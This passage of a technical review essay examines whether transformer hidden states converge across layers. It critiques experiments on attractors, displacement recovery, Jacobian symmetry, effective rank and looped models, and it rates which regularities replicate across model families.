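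dρ/dt = 2e^(βρ) (1 − ρ) ((n − 1)ρ + 1) / (e^β + (n − 1)e^(βρ))

Solving this numerically for 1,000 tokens gives a cosine of 0.9 after about 4.6 units of time if β is 1, 51 if β is 10, and 840,000 if β is 20. One layer corresponds to roughly one unit, so the tokens in a 32-layer model might be almost fully clustered or have barely begun to cluster, depending on β.

The rate of convergence also depends on where the model normalizes. Karagodin, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Normalization in Attention Dynamics*, found that 1 − ρ eventually falls like e^(−2t) if the model normalizes the state after each update, as BERT does, and like 1/t² if it normalizes only the input to attention, as GPT-2 and Llama do. Reducing 1 − ρ a hundredfold takes 2.3 more units of depth t in the first case and ten times the depth in the second.

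The slower kind of clustering needn't bring the tokens closer together. When β is 0, attention weights all tokens equally and adds the same average vector to each. If the model never normalizes the state itself, the differences between tokens stay constant while the shared part grows, as in the example with the vector of length 30, so the cosine between tokens approaches 1.

Other work relaxes some of the assumptions. In *Homogenized Transformers*, tokens can still cluster when every layer has its own random weights. However, *Clustering in Deep Stochastic Transformers* (2026) shows that random value matrices can also send tokens in opposite directions if the randomness is strong enough. *Perceptrons and localization of attention's mean-field landscape* (2026) adds an MLP and finds that tokens cannot all collapse to one point when attention is repulsive. None of these results directly covers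 trained layers, because their weights are neither identical nor independently random.

The closest match is ALBERT, a relative of BERT that, unlike most language models, uses the same weights in every layer. Geshkovski and colleagues ran it on a single Wikipedia paragraph and found that the tokens became more alike over 24 layers, and even more alike when they ran the model for 48.

Training also pushes a language model strongly away from the single cluster, because the model has to predict different next tokens at different positions in a text. If all the final states pointed the same way, the unembedding would produce the same probabilities at every position. Geshkovski and colleagues acknowledge that a single point leaves no room for diversity, and suggest that real models operate in the long phase with several clusters. That is plausible, but according to *A multiscale analysis of mean-field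 transformers in the moderate interaction regime* (2025), earlier results on this phase assumed that the query, key and value matrices were multiples of the identity. With such matrices, attention can only compare and mix whole states, whereas a trained head can pick out particular features and ignore the rest.

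## Evidence for convergence in late layers

Whether trained models converge in their late layers has to be measured, because clustering theory doesn't settle it. The best evidence is that small displacements grow early in the network and shrink in its last layers. Most of the other results are compatible with convergence but have simpler explanations. The clearest attractors occur in looped models, which pass the state through the same layers repeatedly, but these attractors depend on a design feature that ordinary transformers lack.

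### Do related prompts draw together?

Pandey and colleagues claim that prompts with related meanings converge toward attractor-like regions. This is a version of the claim that different inputs approach one another, limited to inputs from the same category. They used ten prompts about animals, ten about vehicles and ten about emotions in GPT-2 small, TinyLlama and Qwen2.5-1.5B. For each layer, they calculated a convergence index:

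CI(l) = D_between(l) − D_within(l)

D_within is the average distance between the pooled states of two prompts in the same category, and D_between is the average distance from the prompts in a category to those outside it. The index is near zero in the early layers and starts to rise about halfway through the network. It peaks at 0.41 in GPT-2, 0.58 in TinyLlama and 0.53 in Qwen2.5. With randomly shuffled category labels, the peaks are only 0.02 to 0.03.

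The index is the difference between D_between and D_within, so it rises if related prompts move together, but also if unrelated prompts move apart, and only the first would be convergence. The random labels don't distinguish the two, because shuffling makes D_within and D_between averages over the same mixture of pairs, so their difference is close to zero for any set of states. The control does show that the categories differ from one another, but they could differ for many reasons.

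One possible reason is shared wording. If the animal prompts had more words in common with each other than with the vehicle prompts, their states would be closer together regardless of how the model processed their meaning. This should already be visible at layer 0, where a pooled state is just an average of starting vectors. The low index in early layers is therefore evidence that shared wording isn't the whole explanation, unless something else keeps the index low there.

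A common offset, meaning a vector that all prompts share, could do that. It cancels out of the distances between raw states, but Pandey and colleagues say they first scaled every state to length 1, a step their formula leaves out. Suppose each state is the sum of three perpendicular parts: a common vector of length 10, a category vector of length 1 and an individual vector of length 1. After scaling, prompts in the same category are 0.14 apart and prompts in different categories are 0.20 apart, so the index is 0.06. If the common vector shrinks to length 1 in a later layer and the other parts stay the same, the distances become 0.82 and 1.15, and the index rises to 0.34. The higher index would look like convergence, although prompts in the same category are now almost six times as far apart.

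The scaling does rule out growing vector length as an explanation. Without it, an index based on ordinary distances would double if all states doubled in length. To deal with the other explanations, one could subtract the average state, report the two distances separately and use the same sentence frame for every category.

The size of the index in GPT-2 is also puzzling. Heimersheim and Turner found that the first token's state becomes enormously long in GPT2-XL, and Pandey and colleagues include this token because they average over all tokens except padding. Suppose the first token's state is 30 times as long as each of nine others and points the same way in every prompt, while the others point in unrelated directions. After scaling, the pooled states of different prompts would typically be only 0.14 apart, too small a distance to allow an index of 0.41. Recomputing the index without the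 first token would show how much that token affects it.

### The last layers of GPT-2

Pandey and colleagues are inconsistent about where the convergence happens. They say the index rises monotonically, which would put its peak at the last layer, but elsewhere they place the convergence in the middle half of the network.

Their other measurements suggest that GPT-2's states do not converge in the last layers. In the middle half, the cosine similarity between successive pooled states is 0.70 to 0.85, so the state turns by 32 to 46 degrees per layer. In the last quarter, the similarity drops to between 0.60 and 0.70, and the state turns by 46 to 53 degrees. The final normalization may account for part of the drop, because the software they used applies it before saving the last state, but this affects only one transition. If steps became small in late layers, we would expect the similarity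 to rise.

Another experiment compared 15 ambiguous words in two contexts each, such as "bank" in "river bank" and "savings bank". In GPT-2, the distance between a word's two states starts at 0.11, begins to grow steadily around layer 5 and reaches 0.67 at the last layer. Matched pairs without an ambiguous word hardly separate. The ambiguous words' states diverge rather than converge, although this would be compatible with a separate attractor for each meaning.

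These numbers need replication before anyone relies on them. Pandey and colleagues describe the increase from 0.11 to 0.67 as a factor of 5.6, but it is 6.1, and a figure caption gives a ratio of 6.5 and attributes it to "mock data". They also stress that all their findings are observational, so the findings don't show that the geometry affects what the model predicts.

### Moving a state to see whether it returns

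A more direct test for an attractor is to displace a state and check whether it returns to its former path. In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts ran this test on Llama 3.1 8B with a single prompt, "I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I can't do that." They laid a grid, typically 10 by 10, over the plane of the first two principal components. They converted each grid point back into a full state of 4,096 numbers and substituted it for the original state before the attention sublayer of layer 0, 7, 15, 23 or 31. They then followed the path for up to 12 recordings, which span six layers.

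States displaced at layers 7, 15 and 23 recovered best, with paths that varied less and had a lower mean squared error relative to the undisturbed path. States displaced at layer 0 often ended far from that path, and displacements at layer 31 had an even more drastic effect. Fernando and Guitchounts conclude that Llama has attractor-like dynamics in its lower layers, and they do not claim an attractor in the late layers. "Middle layers" would describe the result better, since layer 23 is almost three quarters of the way through the network and layer 0 recovered poorly.

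A rival explanation is that later layers add so much to the state that the displacement becomes small relative to it. The angle between the displaced and undisplaced states would then shrink even though the distance between them stayed the same, as in the earlier example with the added vector of length 30. On a plot scaled to fit the whole path, the displacement would seem to have mostly disappeared.

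This explanation fits the order of the layers quite well. Steps in Llama 3.1 8B are short in the early layers and longer later, so the six layers after layer 0 would swamp a displacement least. Layer 31 is the last layer if the count starts at 0, so hardly anything can swamp a displacement there. But swamping doesn't change the absolute distance, so it can't explain a lower mean squared error in the plane.

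The grid might explain the lower error. If it covered the same area at every layer, as the description suggests, the displacements differed in size from layer to layer. The grid is centered on the average of all layers, and the undisturbed path probably passes closest to this average in the middle of the network. Suppose the grid runs from −10 to 10 on both axes. Its points have an average squared distance of 81 from a state at (0, 0), but 181 from a state at (10, 0). The error would therefore be less than half as large for the state in the center, even if no state recovered at all.

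The substitutes were probably also far too long for layer 0, where states are much shorter than the average over all layers. Sublayers that normally work on short states would then add too little to correct the substitutes.

Dividing each distance by its value just after the displacement would make the layers comparable. Measuring the distance in all 4,096 dimensions would also help, because the substitution erases everything about the original state outside the plane, and a path could return to its old place in the plot without recovering any of that information. Fernando and Guitchounts acknowledge that their method may not show how the model responds to subtler changes, and they suggest adding noise or exchanging states between texts.

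### Small displacements grow early and shrink late

Jaca and colleagues made subtler changes, shifting the starting vector of one token slightly in several directions. They then measured how far apart the resulting states were after each layer of their distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model. The distances grew rapidly in the first few layers, stayed about the same through the middle of the network and decreased in the last layers. The results were qualitatively the same for Phi-4-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter Microsoft model.

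This is better evidence of contraction than a falling angle would be, because they measured absolute distance. States usually grow longer with depth, and that can't make an absolute distance smaller. The distance can only fall if changes in the late sublayers' outputs partly cancel the displacement. (The final normalization could also shrink the distance if it is included in the last recorded state, but it would affect only that state.)

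The decrease is surprising given their other measurements. For each MLP, Jaca and colleagues calculated the average squared factor by which it stretches a displacement of its input in a random direction. This factor is above 1 in all but the first few layers and increases toward the end of the network. So the MLPs stretch random displacements most in the late layers, where the actual differences between states decrease. The two results are compatible if the change in a late MLP's output tends to oppose the displacement that caused it. Measuring the angle between the two would test this directly.

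In the middle layers, the distance is nearly proportional to the size of the initial shift, with a slope of 0.993 on logarithmic axes, where exact proportionality would give 1. The layers therefore act on these shifts almost like a linear map. Very small shifts are an exception, because rounding errors set a lower limit on the measured distance. We can't infer from this result how far a state could be shifted before it failed to return.

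It also doesn't show how late layers affect displacements that first occur there. By the time a shift of the starting vector reaches the last few layers, the earlier layers have changed its direction. Late layers might reduce displacements in these directions but amplify one in a random direction. Introducing displacements directly at, say, three quarters of the depth would settle this.

Jaca and colleagues interpret the late decrease as the model committing to a next token. That is plausible, since texts with the same likely continuation need not remain different in other ways. But the decrease doesn't erase the original shift. When the model generated text from slightly different starting vectors, about 90% of pairs began with identical tokens, while their hidden states still differed, and then separated abruptly once a single token differed. Attention in every layer uses the states of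 earlier tokens at that depth, including in the middle layers, where the differences are largest. A small difference at the last layer of one token therefore doesn't guarantee that the next tokens will be the same.

### Why late layers look symmetric

*Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026) calculates Jacobians for every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B, using 1,000 passages from WikiText-2. It averages each layer's Jacobians over the passages and compares the 64 input directions that the average Jacobian stretches most with the 64 output directions it sends them to. The overlap, which the paper calls self-alignment, is 1 if the two sets span the same subspace, as they do for a symmetric matrix, and about 0.016 if they are unrelated in 4,096 dimensions.

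In all three models, self-alignment is lower in early layers than in late ones. In Llama it rises from 0.04 at layer 2 to about 0.70 at layer 29. The researchers describe this as a change from layers that mostly rotate displacements to layers that are nearly symmetric. Jaca and colleagues see a parallel with how their displacements grow and later shrink.

But a layer with a symmetric Jacobian needn't contract displacements, since the identity matrix is symmetric and leaves them unchanged. The residual connection adds this matrix to the Jacobian and seems to account for most of the symmetry. When Fernando and Guitchounts subtracted it, the self-alignment of the remainder was below about 0.20 at every layer of Llama. The size of the remainder relative to the whole Jacobian fell from 0.96 to 0.52 over the layers. These results are what one would expect if the residual connection were the reason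 for the increasing symmetry, although Fernando and Guitchounts say the results rule this out.

Even the last layers still respond substantially to a displacement. If a layer's own response is unrelated to the displacement, a ratio of 0.52 means the response is about 0.6 times as long as the displacement, and a typical random displacement would grow by 17%. The late layers could still contract displacements if their responses opposed them, but neither self-alignment nor this ratio measures whether they do.

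The eigenvalues give no support for late contraction in particular. In Llama, the share of eigenvalues larger than 1 in magnitude is lowest in the middle layers, at 17% to 30%, and the magnitudes spread out again in late ones. (Eigenvalues say little about growth over several layers anyway.)

Fernando and Guitchounts also report that about 98% of the eigenvalues are complex, which they interpret as a sign that the model rotates information at every depth. But a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of independent Gaussian numbers has about 51 real eigenvalues on average, so 98.8% are complex. Adding the identity matrix doesn't change this percentage. The high share of complex eigenvalues is therefore not a sign of anything the model has learned.

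A more basic limitation is that the researchers calculated the Jacobians by passing each last-token state through a copy of the layer without any other tokens. With only one token to attend to, attention gives it a weight of 1. In a real passage, the last token might give itself a weight of 0.05, which would make its direct effect through attention 20 times weaker. The calculation also leaves out any change in how the token distributes its attention over the rest of the text. The results therefore describe the MLPs better than they describe whole layers in context.

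### Seven directions out of 4,096

To find out how layers act together, Fernando and Guitchounts multiplied the Jacobians from a given layer to the last and calculated the effective rank of the product:

effective rank = exp( −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ ), where pᵢ = σᵢ² / Σⱼ σⱼ²

The σᵢ are the singular values of the product. If a map stretches n directions equally and removes all others, its effective rank is n. In Llama, the effective rank is about 436 for the last layer alone but only 6.7 for all 32 layers together. It is 5.9 for Gemma's 42 layers and about 42 for OLMo. The researchers conclude that only about seven of Llama's 4,096 input directions remain after the last layer.

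Effective rank measures how unevenly a map stretches displacements, and it can be low without any contraction. For example, a map that stretches one direction a thousandfold and leaves the other 4,095 unchanged has an effective rank of 1.06, although no displacement gets smaller. A direction that the layers stretch relatively little can still determine which of two otherwise equally likely words the model favors, so it is also risky to equate effective rank with the number of features the model can pass on, as Fernando and Guitchounts do.

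Their own experiment suggests that amplification plays a large part. They split each Jacobian into a part determined by its eigenvalues and a remainder. The remainder is like the term 2y in the earlier example, where a matrix first lengthens a displacement although both its eigenvalues are 0.5. Removing the remainder from every layer raised the effective rank in Llama from 7.1 to 45.4. Restoring it lowered the rank again and made the combined Jacobian larger by several orders of magnitude. When they replaced the remainder with random numbers of the same overall size, the rank rose to 216, so the remainder's structure matters as well as its size.

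Training contributes to the compression. The researchers repeated the calculation with OLMo's initial random weights, using a checkpoint released by its developers. With these weights, the full product has an effective rank of about 326, roughly eight times the trained value of 42. The true untrained value could be higher, because the calculation kept at most 512 directions for the products. The paper reports a difference of two orders of magnitude, but that figure seems to come from comparing the trained product with a single untrained layer, which has an effective rank of about 4,006.

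Effective rank falls most steeply in the early layers, so the compression is also not specific to late ones. Compression would support a limited kind of convergence if nearby starting states ended up differing mainly along a few directions. Even then, the states could be further apart along those directions than they were at the start.

### Fixed points in looped models

Some newer models pass the state through the same block of layers several times before predicting a token. Because they apply the same function repeatedly, these models can have an attractor in the strict sense. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested four of them on 256 math problems. They ran the looped block 128 times and treated the last state at each layer as an approximate fixed point.

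Huginn-0125, Parcae and a version of Llama converted to a looped model quickly approached their state at loop 128 and stayed close to it. Ouro, which was trained with only four loops, kept drifting. The distance to the state at loop 128 is zero at loop 128 in any model, so the evidence for a fixed point is that the distance becomes small long before then.

Reaching a fixed point doesn't mean that the state stops moving between layers. Suppose the block consists of layer F followed by layer G, and a whole loop returns the state x to where it started:

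G(F(x)) = x

Applying F to both sides gives F(G(F(x))) = F(x), so the state after F also repeats in every loop. But x and F(x) can be far apart. Blayney and colleagues found that the layers generally have separate fixed points, so the state follows the same closed path on each loop. A looped model can therefore take large steps between layers and still have a stable attractor.

Convergence depends strongly on input injection, which means feeding the original input into the block again at every loop. Blayney and colleagues use a description from the developers of Parcae:

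x(t+1) = A x(t) + B e + R(x(t), e)

Here x(t) is the state after t loops, e is the original input, A and B are matrices, and R contains the nonlinear part. If one ignores R, the state settles down whenever all eigenvalues of A are smaller than 1 in magnitude. In the simplest case, A multiplies the state by a number ρ, and the fixed point is B e / (1 − ρ). It depends on the input, so different texts still end up in different places. In the trained models with input injection for which the researchers report it, the largest eigenvalue of A has a magnitude between 0.24 and 0.52. (For Huginn-0125, which has the lowest value, the linear description doesn't strictly apply, because the model also normalizes the state itself.)

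An ordinary residual connection corresponds to ρ = 1, so the linear part passes the old state to the next loop without shrinking it. To isolate the effect of ρ, Blayney and colleagues trained small Parcae models with ρ fixed at values from 0.25 to 1 and up to 16 loops. With ρ = 1, the states kept getting longer, and the predictions got worse when the models ran more loops than in training. Both remained stable with ρ = 0.25.

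States that keep growing in length can also appear to reach a fixed point. This happened in 12-layer looped models with random weights, which normalized the input to each sublayer and had no input injection. Their states had high cosine similarity to the supposed fixed point, but they were growing without limit, so each loop changed their direction less and less. Llama and GPT-2 also normalize the input to each sublayer and have no input injection, so high cosine similarity between their late states could be misleading for the same reason.

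Almost all tokens in the stable models reach a fixed point. In Huginn-0125, about 0.02% of tokens do something else, such as circling through several states or drifting slowly. With a long system prompt that describes the assistant's character, the share rises to 0.14%. These percentages depend on thresholds chosen by inspecting plots, but the exceptions were also rare with other settings.

The looped models resemble ordinary ones in how their attention changes over the layers of a block. For example, the converted Llama largely keeps the pattern of the original. This similarity doesn't imply that the original Llama also has fixed points, because it uses every layer only once and has no input injection. A model can also predict well without reaching a fixed point, as Ouro does within its trained number of loops.

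### How far the evidence goes

The table compares the claims with what the experiments measured. None of these studies defined an attractor from one set of texts and tested whether new texts approach it. They also didn't measure the layer at which the most likely token stops changing. The lens that Lombardo and colleagues trained suggests that the prediction forms gradually rather than suddenly becoming fixed at the end.

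| Claim | Measurement | Layers | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related texts approach one another | Convergence index in three small models (Pandey and colleagues) | Middle to late | Categories become more distinct, but related texts may not move closer together |
| Steps become small | Angle between successive states in GPT-2 (Pandey and colleagues) | Last quarter | No, the state turns more than in the middle; in Llama 3.1 8B, it turns less with depth |
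| Displaced states return | States rebuilt from two components, one prompt in Llama 3.1 8B (Fernando and Guitchounts) | Best at 7, 15 and 23, worst at 0 and 31 | Weak evidence for the middle layers and none for the late ones |
| Small displacements shrink | Distance between slightly shifted inputs in two models (Jaca and colleagues) | Last few | The best evidence for late contraction, but only for shifts made at the start |
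| Late layers are symmetric and therefore stable | Self-alignment of Jacobians in three models (Fernando and Guitchounts) | Late | The symmetry comes mostly from the residual connection and doesn't imply contraction |
| Few directions survive | Effective rank of multiplied Jacobians (Fernando and Guitchounts) | Whole network, steepest early | Layers stretch displacements very unevenly, but needn't shrink them |
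| Repeated layers reach a fixed point | Distance to the state after 128 loops (Blayney and colleagues) | Looped block | Yes in three of four looped models, but this doesn't carry over to ordinary ones |

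## Which regularities hold across models, sizes and training

Most experiments on convergence covered no more than four models. Broader evidence supports a few other findings, especially that state vectors get longer with depth and that training straightens the paths of sentences. Training also somewhat straightens paths through the layers in many models, but these paths are roundabout in BERT-type models. Several other results come from a single model family. The stochastic equation of Sarfati and colleagues fits the middle layers of four further models but fails at the last layer of three, possibly only because of how the software saves that layer's state.

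### When a second model confirms the first

A convincing replication uses the same measure, the same kind of token position and the same null model on an independently trained model. A similar-looking plot isn't enough, because even a random walk makes a smooth curve on two principal components, so two models can produce the same curve without having anything else in common. Code Llama started from the weights of Llama 2, so the two aren't independent and we should expect them to share many properties.

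Studies that describe token paths as low-dimensional report different findings. Sarfati and colleagues found that 256 of 1,024 directions preserve most of GPT-2 medium's predictions. *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning* reports that 40 directions account for about half the variance in paths from eight models with 2 to 70 billion parameters, several of them instruction-tuned. According to *Reasoning emerges from constrained inference manifolds in large language models* (2026), reasoning paths collapse onto low-dimensional manifolds in every model tested, across families and sizes.

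The three results count dimensions differently. The first counts directions that the output needs, the second counts directions of high variance, and the third measures intrinsic dimension. The 40 directions also describe steps from sentence to sentence, not from layer to layer. All three results could be true of the same model, but none replicates another.

### The stochastic equation in four more models

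Sarfati and colleagues came closer to a true replication when they passed chunks of *Walden* through Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.2 3B. These models have 16 to 32 layers and vectors of 2,048 to 4,096 numbers. In the middle layers, the residuals follow the same formula as in GPT-2 medium. The first few layers deviate from it in every model. The last layer also follows it in Llama 2, but in Mistral 7B and both Llama 3.2 models the extrapolation misses by much more than the formula predicts.

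The same formula fits GPT-2 medium and Llama 2, but the rate of growth differs, so the parameters fitted to one can't be used for the other. With the fitted values of k, the typical residual grows about sevenfold from layer 2 to the last layer of GPT-2 medium, and about 57-fold in Llama 2.

The replication is also incomplete, because Sarfati and colleagues report their controls with random tokens and random weights only for GPT-2. These controls matter because matching singular vectors by rank could produce much of the pattern by itself, and we would then expect the same statistics in many models, whatever their layers do. Running the analysis on Llama 2 with random weights would show whether the pattern depends on training in that model too.

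Another problem with the Llama 2 statistics is that they come from only 1,000 chunks in a space of 4,096 dimensions. A table of 1,000 states has at most 1,000 nonzero singular values, so the data don't determine how to stretch the other 3,096 directions. The residuals lie within the 1,000 directions of the predicted layer's cloud, so they can't be equally large in all directions, even if they look similar along each of the original coordinates.

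The fitted map may also work poorly on new text, because it discards any part of a new state outside those 1,000 directions. A state in a random direction would keep 24% of its squared length. Real states probably keep much more, since they concentrate in fewer directions, but measuring how much would require a test on held-out chunks.

### Why the last layer might not fit

Sarfati and colleagues conjecture that fine-tuning or realignment causes the anomalies, since changes to the first and last layers might not spread deep into the network. This explanation fits poorly with two of the models they name. Mistral 7B v0.1 has the anomaly, but Aubry and colleagues list it as a base model, separate from its instruction-tuned version. GPT-2 is also a base model, and its early layers deviate too.

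A simpler explanation is that the last recorded state has already gone through the final normalization. Sarfati and colleagues take their states from `hidden_states`, an output of the Hugging Face Transformers library. For Llama and Mistral models, its last entry is normally the state after that normalization. The researchers say that their paths exclude the final normalization, but only while describing GPT-2, before they turn to the other models.

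Normalization could enlarge the residuals just by rescaling the states. If it makes every state four times as long, the residuals also become four times as long and their variance becomes 16 times as large. In Llama 2, the formula predicts that the variance will grow by only 31% from one layer to the next.

It could also shift the average residual, which is off in Llama 3.2 1B. Normalization removes most differences in length between states, but the extrapolation carries over the differences from the earlier layer. The predicted and true clouds still have the same mean square along each singular vector, so where the predicted values vary more, their average must be smaller. If the values along the shared path have a standard deviation of 30% of their mean before normalization and are all equal afterward, the predicted average is 4% too small. Where the shared path is long, this error could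 be noticeable next to the residuals of individual texts.

Pythia-160M provides some independent evidence, since it's a base model and Quemy states that his final transition includes the normalization. At that transition, an affine map explains 66% of the variance in the steps, while the nearest-neighbor estimate explains 96%. At every other layer, the gap between the two methods is at most 20 percentage points. Normalization can therefore make a last layer look unusual when analyzed with a linear method, even without fine-tuning.

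Llama 2 is the hardest case for this explanation. If the researchers saved its states the same way, its last state would also have been normalized, but they report no anomaly there. The normalized states may happen to have about the length that the trend predicts. Some of the anomaly in the other models could also be real, since Csordás and colleagues found that the last few layers of Llama 3.1 add unusually large contributions.

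Recomputing the residuals with the last state saved just before the normalization would show how much of the anomaly remains. If fine-tuning causes the remaining anomaly, that anomaly should be larger in the instruction-tuned version of Mistral 7B than in the base model.

### Two Pythia models disagree about length

Quemy repeated his analysis on Pythia-410M, which has 24 layers instead of 12, and the main results held. With 16 components, the quadratic drift predicts held-out steps better than the affine drift at all 24 transitions, explaining a median of 83% of the variance compared with 76%. With 64 components, it is better at only nine transitions. The cause seems to be too little data, because the quadratic drift then needs 2,145 coefficients per coordinate and there are only 9,549 training paths. When Quemy cut the training set for Pythia-160M to the same size, the quadratic drift also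 predicted worse than the affine drift there, at eight of the twelve transitions.

Pythia-410M's drift doesn't point toward denser regions either. Quemy got the same result for Pythia-160M on a second collection of texts, the Pile.

Tokens also keep their ranking by angle to the average direction in both models. The share of the variation in this angle that comes from lasting differences between tokens is 75% in Pythia-160M and 77% in Pythia-410M. On the Pile, it is 67% for Pythia-160M. The rankings by vector length and by concentration in a few coordinates do not replicate:

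| Ranking | Pythia-160M, first to last state | Pythia-410M, first to last state |
|---|---|---|
| Vector length | −0.17 | +0.47 |
| Participation ratio | −0.59 | +0.59 |

These results don't yet show that model size causes the differences. The two models differ in depth and width, and Quemy used fewer than half as many paths for the larger one. He matched the number of paths when he compared the drifts, but he reports no matched comparison for the rankings.

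Token frequency could also influence the ranking by length. After the final normalization, individual states have similar lengths, so the length of a token's average state mostly reflects how much its states agree. Suppose each state has length 1, half of its squared length comes from a component shared by all occurrences of the token, and the rest is unrelated from one occurrence to the next. The average of five states then has a length of about 0.77, and the average of a thousand has a length of about 0.71. Rare tokens would therefore tend to rank higher, and a different selection of tokens could change the correlation. The comparison would be fairer if it used the same tokens for both models, with equal numbers of occurrences, and took the last state before normalization.

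The results that hold in both models have been tested only in the Pythia family. EleutherAI trained all the Pythia models on the same data in the same order, so agreement between two of them is weaker evidence of a general pattern than agreement between, for example, Pythia and Llama.

### Thirty models and their training

Aubry and colleagues have the broadest evidence on depth paths. They studied models from more than eight organizations, ranging from the smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, to 70-billion-parameter Llama models. Training data ranged from 54 billion tokens for one of the Phi models to 15 trillion for Llama 3. Some of the models, such as Falcon 40B Instruct, were instruction-tuned. This variety makes it unlikely that the partial straightness of depth paths is a quirk of one training recipe.

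Paths straighten during training in other Pythia models much as they do in Pythia 12B. The architecture and data source stay the same within a training run, so this is better evidence that training plays a role than a comparison between finished models would be. But the evidence comes from a single model family, and straighter paths may not be what makes a model predict better.

The alignment of leading singular vectors between layers, which Aubry and colleagues call coupling, also increases during training. In Pythia 6.9B and 12B, it is low at initialization and rises throughout training, while accuracy improves.

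How coupling changes with depth depends on the model family. In Llama models, it is highest in the middle layers and rises slightly again at the end. In Gemma models, it starts high and steadily declines. In Phi models, it is much lower in the first layer, jumps immediately afterward and falls slightly toward the end.

### Coupling and benchmark scores

Aubry and colleagues found that, across models, average coupling correlates strongly with scores on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which combines six benchmarks (R² = 0.8, p ≈ 10⁻⁹). These figures imply a sample of roughly 25 models. Coupling predicted scores better than parameter count, depth or vector size did. They suggest that simpler paths may help models generalize, but the correlation is with coupling, not with the straightness of the paths.

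The amount of training could explain the correlation. Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B both have 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, but Llama 3 was trained on more than seven times as many tokens and has a benchmark score of 62.4, against 51.0 for Llama 2. If longer training raises both coupling and benchmark scores, the two will correlate even if coupling doesn't improve performance. Parameter count, depth and vector size don't measure the amount of training, so it isn't surprising that they predict scores less well. A regression that included the number of training tokens would be a better test, although it would still omit data quality.

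The p-value is also calculated as if the models were independent, but many of them are related. Code Llama and Orca 2, for example, both started from Llama 2, so the evidence is weaker than it would be from the same number of independent models. Comparing whole families, or testing whether the correlation holds within each family, would help. The Pythia models alone would not be enough for this, because they were all trained on 300 billion tokens and their scores range only from 32.8 to 39.3.

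Aubry and colleagues also trained three vision transformers to classify images and found an R² of 0.93 between coupling and test accuracy. But they compared checkpoints from the same training runs, and any two quantities that rise steadily during training will correlate strongly across them. Changing coupling directly while keeping the amount of training fixed would be a much better test of whether it affects accuracy.

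### Where the architecture changes the path

The paths of BERT-type models are more roundabout than those of GPT-2 and Llama, probably in large part because of where BERT-type models place their normalization. OLMo 2, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, uses a third arrangement: it normalizes each sublayer's output before adding it to the state. The length of each contribution therefore depends mostly on a learned scale, and a plot of raw speed in OLMo 2 largely shows those scales. Its MLPs also receive the state without normalization, so they can respond to the state's length as well as its direction.

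Lombardo and colleagues found a similar rise and plateau in effective rank in OLMo 2, which normalizes the output of each sublayer, and in most Qwen2.5 models, which normalize the input. The pattern therefore doesn't seem to depend on which of the two a model normalizes.

Architectures with hyper-connections raise a more basic difficulty, because each token has several parallel residual streams and no single obvious path through the layers. Each sublayer reads a weighted mix of the streams and writes its output back to them, and learned weights can also mix the streams with one another. For example, suppose two streams hold (3, 0) and (0, 1), and a layer swaps them. Each stream moves by about 3.2, but their sum stays at (3, 1), so the size of the step depends on whether we measure the individual streams or their sum.

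Mixing can also make the streams converge. If each of two streams keeps 75% of its own content and takes 25% from the other, the difference between them halves at every layer, even if the sublayers add nothing. Researchers who apply path measures to such models should therefore specify whether they follow one stream, the sum of the streams or the mix that the next sublayer reads. They should also include a control that applies only the mixing weights.

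### Sparse models and further training

In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many MLPs, called experts. Two nearly identical states can go to different experts and receive very different updates, so the drift can jump, whereas a linear or quadratic map changes smoothly. Fitting a separate map for each expert would show how much of the fitting error comes from these jumps.

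The depth-path studies by Sarfati, Aubry, Quemy and their colleagues used only dense models, which send every token through the same MLPs. Figliolia and Millidge trained sparse models, but only small ones, so it's risky to assume the linear approximations hold for large mixture-of-experts models.

Instruction tuning and reasoning training start from an existing model, so many properties of its paths may survive. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, by Sun, Dong and colleagues, compares base models with reasoning-trained ones on mathematical problems. The states for successive reasoning steps occupy different subspaces, which become easier to separate in deeper layers. Base models already have this structure. Reasoning training mainly makes the path arrive earlier in the subspaces associated with finishing.

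This is evidence of continuity through training, but it concerns sequence paths. One could test depth paths by comparing a base model with its tuned version on the same tokens. Aubry and colleagues include several such pairs, but they do not report directly comparing how straight the two versions' paths are.

Jaca and colleagues found that small displacements shrink in the late layers of two small models, and there is some evidence of this in a larger model, Llama 3 8B. Aubry and colleagues added noise to the last token's starting vector in that model. With little noise, the disturbed and undisturbed states were more similar in direction at the last layer than at the first. This is compatible with shrinking but doesn't replicate it, because later layers could also make the directions more similar by adding the same vector to both states.

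### Ratings

In the table, "replicated" means that the same measure gave a similar result in independently trained models, even if some of the tests omitted the null model. A replicated pattern can still have a trivial explanation. "Seen once" includes results from several models of a single family.

| Regularity | Rating | Largest model tested | Newest model tested | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
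| States get longer with depth | Replicated | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 70B | BERT-type models limit the length, and some other models have layers where it falls |
| Steps become smaller relative to the state after the middle | Model-dependent | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen 3 32B | Qwen 3 keeps making large contributions in late layers |
| Depth paths are straighter than unrelated steps | Model-dependent: replicated in GPT-type models, reversed in BERT-type ones | Llama 3 70B | Qwen2 7B | The paths are still far from straight |
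| Sentence paths straighten toward the middle layers | Replicated | Gemma 2 27B | Gemma 2 27B | Overlapping context may explain most of it |
| Residuals follow the formula of Sarfati and colleagues | Replicated in middle layers | Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B | Llama 3.2 1B and 3B | Controls only in GPT-2, and the method may create the pattern |
| A quarter of the directions preserves most of the prediction | Seen once | GPT-2 medium | GPT-2 medium | Cuts at every layer may overstate the number needed |
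| The drift doesn't follow the density of states | Seen once | Pythia-410M | Pythia-410M | Only one model family |
| Tokens keep their rank by angle and density | Seen once | Pythia-410M | Pythia-410M | Word frequency may contribute |
| Tokens keep their rank by length and concentration | Model-dependent | Pythia-410M | Pythia-410M | Only the larger of two models shows it, and the numbers of tokens differ |
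| Depth paths are straighter at the ends of sentences | Seen once | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B | Attached punctuation may be responsible |
| Small displacements grow early and shrink late | Replicated in two small models | Phi-4-mini, 3.8B | Phi-4-mini | Only for shifts of the starting vector |
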